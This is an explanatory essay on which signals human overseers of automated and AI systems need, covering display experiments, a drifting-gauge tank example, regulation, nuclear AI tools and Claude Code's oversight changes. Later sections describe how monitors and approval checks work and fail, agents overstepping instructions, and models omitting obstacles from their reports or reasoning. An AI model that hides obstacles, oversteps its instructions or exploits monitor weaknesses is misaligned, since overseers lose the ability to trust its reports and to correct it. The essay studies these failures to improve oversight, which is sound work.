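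Alarms that staff have switched off can be as dangerous as alarms they have stopped noticing. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of serious alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the events ended in a patient's death. The causes included alarm fatigue, alarms that staff couldn't hear, and alarms that someone had turned off or set to the wrong limits. Reporting was voluntary, so the true total was probably higher.

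### Shapes, numbers and unfamiliar faults

Only a controlled experiment can show what the same people would have done with another display. Accidents and ward records can't show this, and neither can the reviews of safety parameter display systems at 57 American reactors, because the inspectors judged the designs and did not compare crews with and without the systems.

In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) trained 20 people to classify a system into one of four states from four variables. Ten saw the values as four separate numbers, and the other ten saw them as a polygon, a composite indicator whose shape depends on all four. After training, the experimenters limited viewing time to 100%, 50% and 25% of what each person had needed without a limit.

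| Time limit | Four numbers: average viewing time | Correct | Polygon: average viewing time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7 s | 90% | 1.8 s | 81% |
| 50% | 1.8 s | 88% | 0.9 s | 80% |
| 25% | 0.9 s | 58% | 0.6 s | 73% |

The polygon group was faster to begin with, so its time limits were shorter, and comparing the groups row by row understates the polygon's advantage under time pressure. With about 0.9 seconds to look, people were right 80% of the time with the polygon and 58% with the numbers. With about 1.8 seconds, the numbers were better, at 88% to 81%. So the better display for this task changed somewhere between one and two seconds.

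The polygon group made most of its mistakes on ambiguous cases, in which some values were close to the boundary between two states. People using the numbers were about as accurate on ambiguous cases as on clear ones until time became very short. Coury and Boulette attribute the difference to the difficulty of picking a single value out of a shape. A composite display suits an overseer who must recognize a familiar pattern quickly. The overseer also needs the separate readings to detect an early or unusual fault, in which one value is slightly off and the rest look normal.

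Ecological displays, which show the physical balances in a plant, are meant for unfamiliar faults. In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*, Burns and colleagues (2008) compared them with traditional displays and a more modern conventional design, having licensed operators use all three in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The ecological displays improved situational awareness in scenarios that no procedure covered, mainly while the operators were still detecting the problem. When a procedure was available, the ecological displays did not show a clear advantage on both measures.

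That null result suggests that an experiment using only faults with written procedures would have shown no benefit from the extra information. The positive result is also limited, because situational awareness isn't the same as a safe outcome. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, criticize the usual ways of measuring it as static, subjective and dependent on the scenario. Their analysis of 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants points to training and stress as the main causes of lost awareness, so even an excellent display may affect only part of the problem.

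### Showing the automation's command

When automation runs a process, the overseer normally sees the result but not the command. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested whether showing the command helps an overseer work out the automation's goal.

In theory it should. Suppose a controller is moving a cursor toward a target. Write r for the target's position, y for the cursor's position and u for the command. If the controller pushes in proportion to the remaining distance, then

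u = K × (r − y), and so r = y + u / K

where K is the strength of the push. A supervisor who sees only the cursor has to use its position as a guess at the target, and that guess lags behind. A supervisor who also knows the command can correct for the lag. In a simulation that included a human-like reaction delay, the correction reduced the average error of the guess by about 30%.

In the experiment, ten participants each watched a cursor and three moving targets for 90 seconds at a time and pressed a key to show which target the cursor was following. An experimenter played the part of the automation, giving commands with a joystick. Participants either had no access to the commands, saw a joystick move to match them, or rested a hand on that moving joystick.

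| Access to the command | Time on the correct target | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Seen | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Felt | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between seeing the command and feeling it. Neither differed reliably from having no command. Some participants said they ignored the moving joystick or found it distracting. The comparison with no command is also uneven, because the experimenter followed the targets more accurately in the trials without it, making them easier.

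The study tested ten people on a cursor task, so it can't settle how to supervise a power plant. But it does distinguish how much information a signal contains from how much an overseer gains from it. Both displays presented the same command, but the visual version competed with the targets for the participants' visual attention. When an extra signal doesn't help in a test, the designer should therefore try presenting it differently before concluding that the overseer doesn't need it.

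### When AI advice joins the display

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) added a different kind of signal, advice from an AI, to the simulated formaldehyde plant from the alarm experiment described earlier. Amazu and colleagues had planned four groups with increasing support, from unfiltered alarms up to an AI adviser. This analysis compares people who had on-screen procedures with people who had both the procedures and the AI. It covers 47 participants, although the reported group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48.

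The AI predicted failures before the alarm sounded, identified the root cause, and displayed a shortened procedure with an exact setting for the controls. A probability model based on expert knowledge produced a range for each setting, and a neural network trained by trial and error produced the exact number. If the number fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range.

Eye-tracking maps from 17 of the participants show that, during critical alarms, those with the AI looked more at its suggestion than at the full procedure. The AI group also opened fewer of the detailed plant diagrams. The designers had added one convenient signal without removing the others or making them harder to reach, and that was enough to draw attention away from them.

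The effects on performance were mixed:

| Measure | With the AI, compared with procedures alone |
|---|---|
| Reaction and recovery times | Shorter |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Perceived workload | Lower |
| Recovery of the plant and severity of consequences | About the same |
| Overall performance score | Lower |
| Situational awareness | Lower in the detailed results, higher according to the abstract |

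Abbas and colleagues report these differences between group averages without significance tests, so small ones may be noise. The overall score is also hard to interpret, because they define it by recovery time, yet the AI group had better recovery times and scored lower. They also observed that during an alarm flood, people with the AI had difficulty recovering the plant and following the AI's recommendations precisely.

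The experiment didn't test what happens when the AI is wrong. The researchers treated its recommended settings as optimal, so participants lost nothing by following them without checking. In a real plant, an operator would catch bad advice by checking the procedure and the diagrams, which participants with the AI consulted less. One participant relied on the AI alone, another on the procedures, and a third checked one against the other, so a group average can hide the operators who would miss an error.

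In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), military commanders in a simulated command center did better when the display used an eye tracker to decide where to place subtle visual cues. About 88% of them did not notice the cues. Such cues avoid the distraction that Gilbert and colleagues' participants complained about, and they leave every signal on the screen. But overseers who don't know that a program is guiding their eyes can't allow for its mistakes.

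### Faults that nobody scripted

Like the control-room tests in the previous section, most of these experiments include only faults that someone thought of. Participants have usually trained on the task and expect something to go wrong. These experiments therefore tend to favor the shorter display, even when researchers run them well.

Small samples add to the problem. Suppose that removing a signal would cause one operator in 50 to miss a serious fault. In a test with 23 operators, there is a 63% chance (0.98²³) that none of them would miss it. The designer might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the signal was unnecessary.

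Some findings should still apply fairly well to other systems. People can't process an alarm every two seconds in a refinery, and there is no reason to expect that they could elsewhere. The trade-off between speed and detail in Coury and Boulette's experiment depends on how people read displays, so it probably applies to other machines, though the crossover time will differ. A finding that operators did just as well without a certain reading is much riskier to transfer, because it depends on the particular faults in the test.

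Someone has to think of an experiment's faults in advance, but experimenters can get closer to unforeseen ones by having someone other than the display's designer choose the faults, keeping them out of the training, and including some that no procedure covers. Burns and colleagues used scenarios without procedures, and those were the ones where the additional information helped.

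## Which signals an overseer of an AI system needs

An AI system and the machine it runs can fail separately. For example, a pump can break while the controller is working well, or the controller can incorrectly assess a plant that is working normally. The overseer therefore needs signals about both the AI and the process.

There is no established list of what to add. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a general framework for human oversight but treat the choice of signals as an open challenge. The main candidates are these:

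| Signal | Failure it can reveal | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| State of the process | Harm that is already developing, whatever the cause | A bad decision that hasn't taken effect yet |
| The AI's inputs | Missing, old or implausible data | A wrong value that looks plausible, or bad reasoning from good data |
| Intended action | A bad decision, before the AI carries it out | Equipment that doesn't obey |
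| Completed action | A stuck valve or a lost command | A wrong action carried out perfectly |
| Confidence | Cases in which the AI has competing answers | Confident mistakes |
| Whether conditions are outside those tested | Unfamiliar situations | Mistakes in familiar situations |
| Stated reasons | A false assumption that the AI writes down | Reasons that sound right but did not drive the decision |
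| Status of the stop control | A stop that someone has disabled or disconnected | Any reason to use it |

Seeing a controller's intended action helps the overseer only if they have time to object. An announcement made half a second before the action serves only as a record. Waiting two minutes would give the overseer a chance to intervene, but many processes can't wait that long.

Confidence scores are harder to use than they seem because an overseer can't judge their reliability from a single case. One of Gaube and colleagues' examples is an AI tool that examines head scans for bleeding and gives each a probability. If the scores are well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 scans scored at 90% will show bleeding, but a radiologist looking at one scan can't check this. Good overall calibration can also hide errors. Suppose half of those 1,000 scans come from an old scanner, where the tool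 is right 80% of the time, and half from a new one, where it is always right. The score is correct on average but wrong for both scanners, and only someone who compares results across many patients can detect this.

A language model's explanation of its decision is another output of the same system, and it may be wrong in the same way as the decision. Explanations can still be useful. An overseer who reads "the pump is off" while standing beside a running pump can see that the explanation is wrong and has reason to question the decision. But Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations and transparency don't guarantee that people will understand a system or intervene reliably.

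Besides a light showing that the stop control is connected, the overseer needs to know what will happen after pressing it. Some machines become safe when the controller stops, while others continue with the last command they received.

### A drifting gauge and an honest summary

Suppose an AI system now adjusts the inlet valve and heating element of the heated tank from the earlier sections, and writes a short status line for the overseer. The factory draws 0.10 liters a second, and the same amount normally flows in.

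The level gauge starts to drift. Its reading rises at a rate equivalent to 72 liters an hour, although the amount of water hasn't changed. The AI responds as a good controller should to a tank that is filling up, and closes the inlet valve slightly until the reading holds steady, at an inflow of 0.08 liters a second. The tank is now losing 0.02 liters a second, or 72 liters an hour. If there are 180 liters above the heating element, the water will drop below it in two and a half hours and the element will burn out.

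For those two and a half hours, the overseer could see the following:

| Signal | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Level reading that the AI receives | Steady |
| Intended action | Keep the inflow at 0.08 liters a second |
| Completed action | The valve is where the AI put it |
| Confidence | High |
| Range check on each input | All values normal |
| Stated reason | Reduced the inflow to keep the level steady |
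| Stop control | Ready |
| Status line | Level steady, water at 60 °C, no faults |

The AI has not hidden anything. Its summary accurately describes the data it received, and its stated reason is the real one. Yet the overseer could read every line of this table and still believe the tank was full.

The flow meters show less water entering the tank than leaving it, which conflicts with the level gauge's steady reading. The heater is drawing about 13 kilowatts instead of the usual 17, which fits an inflow of 0.08 liters a second, so the inflow meter is probably right. If so, either the level gauge is wrong and the tank is emptying, or the outflow meter reads too high and the tank is fine. No calculation from these readings can determine which, so the overseer needs a second measurement of the level or someone to go and look.

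A better check for unfamiliar conditions could also have raised the alarm. Each value here is within its normal range, but the combination is unusual. Statistical methods such as principal component analysis model how readings usually move together and can flag a set that doesn't fit. The overseer would then know that the readings are inconsistent, but not which instrument to distrust.

If the overseer becomes suspicious and stops the AI, but the stop leaves the valve and the heating element at their last settings, the tank will keep emptying with the heat on. A safe stop for this tank has to cut the power to the element.

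### Paths the AI does not control

A float switch just above the element is a cheap way to protect the tank. When the water drops to that height, the switch cuts the heater's power and sounds an alarm through its own wiring. The AI can read the switch too, as long as it can't change the setting, silence the alarm or restore the power.

The float switch is independent of the AI in three respects. It has its own sensor, so the drifting gauge can't affect its reading. Its signal doesn't pass through the AI's software, so a fault there can't change or delay it. And the AI doesn't decide whether the signal reaches the overseer. A design can have some of these kinds of independence without the others. If the display had shown the original level gauge directly, for instance, the signal would have bypassed the AI but still been wrong.

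Large machines already separate protection from routine control for reasons unrelated to AI. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how ATLAS, a large detector at the CERN particle physics laboratory, has a control system for everyday operation and a separate, redundant safety system. The safety system can put equipment into a safe state without going through the control system.

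In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built the same separation into a simulated chemical plant run with the help of AI agents that use language models. The agents watch for faults and propose actions such as starting a standby pump. They work above ordinary automatic controls and 11 independent safety functions that they aren't allowed to bypass. Without the agents, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios.

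They also compared ways of checking each proposed action before the plant carried it out. With three of the four language models, agents whose actions went through a check reduced the number of stops to between five and eight. The results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, are the most interesting for oversight:

| Check on the smallest model's actions | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
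| None | 13 |
| Fixed rules | 7 |
| A language model acting as judge | 15 |

The fixed rules tested whether the action was supported by evidence, within the agent's authority, and compliant with procedures and limits. The difference between 13 and 15 stops could be chance, and a plant stop is an expensive interruption, not an accident. But the results suggest that a second AI opinion is not automatically a useful check. Fixed rules can also fail when their input is wrong. In the tank, a rule that used the drifting gauge would have approved the reduced inflow, as another AI would.

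An AI's intentions, confidence and reasons can only come from the AI itself. An outside program can record them or compare them with results, but it can't measure them independently. Sensors can directly measure the state of the process, the completed actions and the status of the stop control. It therefore seems reasonable to require that the overseer receive, by a path separate from the AI, at least one direct measurement of every safety function, the actual position of any equipment that could cause harm, and the status of the stop control. The overseer also needs to know how old those readings are.

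Separate signal paths cost money, and the extra sensors need testing. Their readings will sometimes contradict the AI's when the AI is right, so the overseer needs a rule for these conflicts, such as switching off the element first and investigating afterwards. The case for separate paths is even stronger when the AI could act to keep something out of its own record, which the next section discusses for coding agents.

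### Available, detected and interpreted

A separate path gets the signal as far as the control room, but the overseer still has to notice it and understand it. Gaube and colleagues make this distinction the center of their account of monitoring. Their framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar, has three conditions:

- **Availability:** the overseer can get the relevant information in time.
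- **Detection:** the overseer notices it among everything else.
- **Interpretation:** the overseer correctly judges what it means and how serious it is.

The accidents in the earlier sections include a failure of each kind. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve's true position was not available, and the staff noticed the off-scale outlet temperature but misinterpreted it. At Milford Haven, the operators had little chance of detecting the most useful signals in the flood of alarms.

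A shorter display can make the necessary signal easier to notice, but it may also leave that signal out. Suppose a crowded display always includes the signal needed in an emergency, but the overseer notices it only 60% of the time and interprets it correctly in 90% of those cases. The overseer then understands 54% of emergencies (0.6 × 0.9). Suppose a shorter display omits the signal in a fifth of emergencies, but the overseer notices it 90% of the time when it is there and interprets it equally well. The overseer then understands about 65% of emergencies (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). The shorter display is better on average, but it gives the overseer no chance of understanding a fifth of emergencies, so the average is a poor guide if those are the worst ones.

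Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer who understands the problem can intervene only if they have the authority and skill to act and a workable action exists. Vyas and Mercangöz found four scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, in which no single action they evaluated would have led to a recovery. Better signals would not have changed that, though they might have helped an overseer prepare for the shutdown.

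The framework also divides the work among people, who need different signals. Someone watching in real time can correct a single output. Developers who look at results over weeks can find a gradual decline in accuracy and retrain the system. Compliance staff can enforce legal and contractual duties. The calibration problem with the two scanners, for example, belongs in a developer's report and would mostly clutter the radiologist's screen. Moving such signals to someone else is one of the safer ways to shorten an overseer's display, provided that person checks them and can reach the overseer quickly.

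Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in four fields: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The framework defines effective oversight as reducing harm, and this result, though useful for planning, isn't evidence that organizations using the template suffer less harm.

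### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the supply of electricity, so the Act could cover an AI system that helps protect a power plant, but probably not an assistant that searches maintenance records.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

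| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks, input data and oversight measures, and help the deployer interpret its output | Which of this information belongs on the screen |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people monitor the system for anomalies, interpret and override its output, stay alert to over-reliance, and stop it in a safe state | Which signals they need, and whether any must bypass the AI |
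| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need; monitoring according to the instructions; keeping automatic logs for at least six months | How many systems one person can watch |

Like the aviation rule on crew information, Article 14 describes what people must be able to do and doesn't list instruments. Several of the candidate signals follow from it fairly directly. An overseer can't detect anomalies without some view of the process and the inputs, and can't rely on a stop control without knowing that it works. Article 14 less clearly requires confidence and stated reasons, because a provider could argue that people can interpret the output without them. The measures also need only be appropriate and proportionate, which gives the provider further grounds to argue.

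The biggest gap in Article 14 is that it doesn't require an independent signal, such as a second sensor. In the tank example, a provider could supply a level display, a confidence score, a written explanation and a working stop button, and the overseer would still see nothing wrong. Other parts of the Act require accuracy and robustness, and a careful assessor might demand a second sensor on those grounds.

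A subtler problem with Article 13 is that it lets a provider put important limits in the instructions for use. If one limit is that the system is unreliable below a certain temperature, the overseer has to remember this when the temperature drops. Of the four levels of visibility, that information is "available on request", and the logs that Article 26 requires are "recorded only".

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in 2026 to delay them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Those standards may settle much of what the articles leave open.

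### Medical controllers and aircraft

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar question with devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment automatically, such as a pump that changes the dose of a drug as the patient's blood pressure changes. Such a controller need not use AI, but it can fail like the one in the tank. A wrong sensor reading leads to a wrong dose, and the dose looks sensible to anyone who sees the same reading.

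The FDA's 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, recommends that manufacturers plan for this. It covers fallback modes, which the device enters when it can no longer control the treatment safely. It also discusses how automation can make the people in charge complacent, or cause them to lose track of the patient's condition or lose the skill to take over. The guidance isn't binding, and it leaves much of the choice of display to the manufacturer, who has to show that clinicians can use its device safely. In the operating room, the anesthesiologists' standards give staff a list of signals that doesn't depend on the controller.

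The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to specifying what the display should show. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks designers to give users an indication of the AI's confidence. It also asks for monitoring of whether inputs and outputs stay within the system's design limits, with a warning to users when they don't. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, covering AI that assists people or works with them in a team. The AI Act's direct requirements largely don't apply to aircraft, so EASA's rules will matter most in a cockpit.

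EASA's approach gives a reviewer something definite to look for. But confidence and range warnings both depend on the data that reach the AI, and they might not have helped in the tank example. They work best when added to the older aviation practice of comparing separate sensors, as the repaired software on the Boeing 737 MAX now does.

### AI in nuclear control rooms today

Most of this is still preparation, at least in American nuclear power. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which quotes an October 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article, reports that companies have offered AI tools to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors, and most have accepted. The tools mainly help with paperwork. Plants have to document everything from equipment faults to cracks in the sidewalk, and language models can search those records and help staff prepare filings. According to the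 article, the two main products, from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon, report to humans and are kept well away from plant operations.

Atomic Canyon developed the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with industry groups. According to Atomic Canyon (2026), NIVA already answers questions from industry documents and finds past events at other plants that resemble a current problem. A third function, which will guide users through troubleshooting, was still in development in August, with a pilot planned for later in the year. Its founder, Trey Lauderdale, said in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the company aims to help workers do more, not to replace them.

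Using NIVA for troubleshooting would bring it closer to the overseer's job, even if it never operates a valve, because suggesting what to check next also influences what people don't check. NIVA's answers cite the original records, so users can verify the answers. But the citations provide an independent check only if people open the records, which they are least likely to do when they are in a hurry.

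Other American tools are already closer to the reactor. Blue Wave AI Labs and two plant operators won an International Atomic Energy Agency award for software that forecasts thermal limits in boiling-water reactors, as Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025) reported. These limits restrict how hard operators can run the fuel, so a wrong forecast could affect a decision about the reactor even though a person makes it. Argonne National Laboratory has developed a diagnostic tool called PRO-AID to help operators run plants. In April 2025 it was still planning to offer the tool to new plants and hoped to interest older ones, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*

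Some officials want much more automation. *Atoms for Algorithms*, a report by the news site 404 Media, describes a presentation in which a US official named Bahran estimated that future AI-controlled plants would need less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations". This estimate doesn't help much in deciding what the overseer should see, because an operator who rarely intervenes during normal operations may still be essential in an accident, and will have had less practice.

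The most ambitious plan comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Modern Physics (2026), which in July 2026 presented a road map for building AI into every stage of a new type of nuclear system, from design to operation and maintenance. The system, called ADANES, combines a particle accelerator with a reactor to produce energy and fuel and to treat spent fuel. The AI planned for it has five layers, and some English-language coverage has confused that AI with ADANES. For example, *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes ADANES as a five-layer AI system for controlling reactors.

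The reactor in this design is subcritical, meaning its chain reaction dies away without a steady supply of neutrons from the accelerator. Switching off the accelerator therefore stops the reaction, though the fuel still needs cooling. The accelerator's off switch could be an unusually good stop control, as long as it works without the AI.

*我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发* (Sun and Zheng, 2026), a Chinese news report based on information from the institute, describes the layers as shared data, models of the plant's physics, control of the physical equipment, coordination among AI agents, and continuous learning. The institute says that combining data, physical models and expert experience resolves the conflict between opaque AI and an industry that can't tolerate safety failures, but it hasn't shown this in an operating plant. *China unveils AI road map to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems*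 (Zhang, 2026) reports that the facility meant to test the engineering is still under construction, and that demonstration and commercial use would come after that.

If an AI system keeps learning in service, the overseer also needs to know which version is running, what has changed since the last tests, and how to return to an earlier version. A warning that conditions are outside those tested is meaningful only if the system has not changed since engineers tested it.

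## Whether showing fewer signals weakens human control of AI

Developers have argued in public about how much of a coding agent's work they need to see. Anthropic has published figures on how well people oversee its agent, Claude Code, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Many developers follow its work in a terminal, a text-only window. In early 2026 Anthropic shortened what Claude Code shows there, first for the files it reads and then for the model's reasoning.

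### "Read 3 files"

Earlier versions of Claude Code showed the name of each file the agent read and how many lines it read. Version 2.1.20 replaced this with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the names, according to *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026).

Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, explained the change on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. When Claude Code came out about a year earlier, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By early 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and its output could overwhelm a terminal, which has little room and only one font size. He wanted to show the most relevant information by default and let people open the rest. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and he said most users preferred it, though he gave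 no figures.

The developers who objected mostly used the file names to steer the agent. One chief technology officer explained that files with "payment" in their names can belong to different parts of a business, and that seeing what the agent opened in the first three seconds was enough to tell whether it had started in the right place. Another developer used to interrupt and supply missing context when the agent opened the wrong files. A third asked what anyone could do with the number of files, which seems a fair question because the agent produces the same line whether it opens the right three files or three irrelevant ones.

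The change was harder on a developer who uses a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud, than on sighted users. Sighted users can skip over a long printout, but this developer has to listen to every line and so had to choose between almost no information and far too much. Someone else in the same discussion wanted the opposite change, an option to hide all the code and show only plans, decisions and questions.

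Anthropic responded by changing the existing verbose mode to restore the file names without the reasoning and most of the other detail. Users who didn't turn it on kept the short version. A third-party patch, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, suggests that a smaller change would have satisfied many of the critics. Claude Code already displayed the names while it was reading, then dropped them when the line collapsed. The patch puts them back in parentheses after the count, or shows just the last name and "+ N more" if there are more than three. Its page links to a request on the code-hosting site GitHub that had drawn 184 reactions. Users of Cursor, another coding tool, had reported a similar loss as a bug. A reply to the January 2026 report, *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, confirmed that the names disappeared once the agent finished reading.

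The second change concerned reasoning, the text a model generates while working toward an answer. Claude Code stopped generating summaries of this text by default in interactive sessions, according to its release notes for April 1 (Anthropic, 2026). Users can turn the summaries back on. Cherny wrote that most people don't look at the reasoning, that leaving out the summaries saves time, and that the change doesn't affect the reasoning itself. Several users replied that they read the text to catch wrong assumptions early or to work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

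Some users also thought the agent's work had become worse. Paxton's *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget* describes how Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 sessions. She found that as the share of hidden reasoning rose from 1.5% to 100% over about a week, the agent shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Cherny disputed the link and pointed out that saved sessions without visible reasoning could mislead anyone who analyzed them.

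Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three other changes: a lower default level of effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. The users were right that something had gone wrong, but the timing doesn't show that hiding the text caused it. Hiding the text did make the problem harder to diagnose from outside, because saved sessions no longer showed how much the model had reasoned.

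### The case for showing less

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But reading 200 requests a day properly, at 30 seconds each, would take an hour and 40 minutes.

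Many people avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Asking people to approve every action can therefore leave them with less control than asking them to approve only a few important ones.

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a second AI model to check actions that could do damage and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to prompting the user.

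Anthropic compared the two arrangements by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged.

| Comparison | Human approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped in the study | 13.6% | 89% |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for | 6.3% | 2.4% |

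The study is better evidence than the real sessions because the testers and auto mode faced the same commands. In the real sessions, people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers protecting their own code.

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. The testers also became less watchful, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

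Fatigue can explain why the share of dangerous commands people caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed five out of six at the start. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Showing fewer requests would not by itself solve either problem.

People do object when they are asked a better question. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans are more open to disagreement than commands, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, a plan puts the main decisions in one place before the agent acts on them, and people evidently read it.

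The automatic check provides some of the best evidence for leaving signals out. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's own prose and the output of its tools. When engineers put those back, the check did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. They suspect that the agent's framing influenced the verdict and that a shorter record was easier to read. But when they also removed the user's messages, the check blocked actions that users had clearly requested. The effect therefore depends on which signals are removed, and here the agent's own prose was the one most worth removing.

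Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, said in an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the team was moving toward a world in which "humans don't need to be in the loop". For now, a responsible engineer reviews every change to the core of the product, while an AI reviewer handles more and more of the outer layers alone.

### The case against

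An overseer who sees only the agent's dangerous commands can stop a disaster but may not notice ordinary mistakes. For example, an agent that fixes the wrong payment system may never run a command that looks dangerous. The developers who wanted to see file names were mostly worried about this kind of mistake, which Anthropic's safety figures don't cover.

They also used the details to learn how the agent behaves. Wu told Willison that in the early days she read every permission request extremely carefully and often refused, asking whether the agent had checked a particular file. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar said he no longer remembers pressing "yes". Both now rely on auto mode, but they had the chance to learn by watching the agent closely. A developer who starts with the short display gets less of that practice and may be worse at recognizing when to intervene.

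That is an inference, and none of Anthropic's figures measures whether users lose skill. But Futurism describes developers at Claude Code workshops in London who felt pushed out of programming and worried about who would be accountable when something went wrong. Wu answered that the system was "incredibly secure" and that Anthropic had communicated too little about its controls, but security doesn't help a developer judge the quality of the code.

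Hiding a signal can also leave the maker better informed than the overseer. When a user complained about invented details in Claude Code's answers, Cherny looked at the data from those sessions. The model had done no reasoning before the answers with invented details, while the answers that followed deep reasoning were correct. These were a few sessions from one user, so they don't establish a general rule. But a small indicator of how much the model reasoned before each answer might have warned the user, and would hardly have cluttered the screen.

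The overseer also depends on whoever designed the display. Anthropic has good reasons to want a fast, uncluttered product, but it also sells that product and sets the defaults. A developer who approves what appears on the screen controls only what Anthropic and the agent put there.

### When an AI leaves something out of its report

When displays show fewer signals, overseers rely more on the agent's own summary of its work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's announcement of two models released in November 2026, reports that they did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these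 omissions.

A model's behavior can therefore improve while its reports get worse, so an overseer who trusts one version can't assume the next will disclose as much. Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements, which the overseer can at least check.

Suppose an agent runs into an obstacle in 25 of 500 tasks. If it fails to mention one obstacle in five, the overseer receives 480 reports that mention no obstacle, and 5 of them are misleading. If a new version fails to mention two in five, there are 485 such reports, and 10 are misleading. The number of misleading reports has doubled, but the overseer would probably not notice the change from 480 to 485.

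A count that doesn't come from the agent can reveal what the agent's report leaves out. Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a program and run its 240 tests, but 30 of them need a file that is missing. The agent runs the other 210 and reports, truthfully, that all the tests it ran passed. A busy developer might well approve the update. A line taken directly from the testing software, "240 expected, 210 run, 30 skipped", would show that some tests never ran. The inflow and outflow meters on the heated tank serve the same purpose.

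Reading the model's reasoning is a less dependable check. A commenter in Cherny's discussion quoted older Anthropic research on whether models disclose the hints they use to answer questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Users still find the reasoning useful. One developer runs software that interrupts the agent whenever its reasoning contains "pragmatic" or "pre-existing issue", which he takes as signs that it is about to avoid the real problem. Another replied that some issues in his projects really were pre-existing. The reasoning can therefore alert an overseer to a possible problem, but it can't reliably rule one out.

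### What is measured and what is inferred

The two sides rely on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Who makes it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve nearly every permission request | Anthropic | Measured in real use |
| People miss most dangerous commands, and miss more as a session goes on | Anthropic | Measured with 1,053 testers |
| The automatic check works better without the agent's own prose and tool output | Anthropic | Measured on a small set of real cases |
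| Most users prefer the short display | Cherny | Stated without figures |
| File names help developers catch mistakes early | Developers who replied to Cherny | Personal experience |
| Overseers who see less lose the skill to take over | The FDA raises this risk for automated medical devices | Inferred from other industries |
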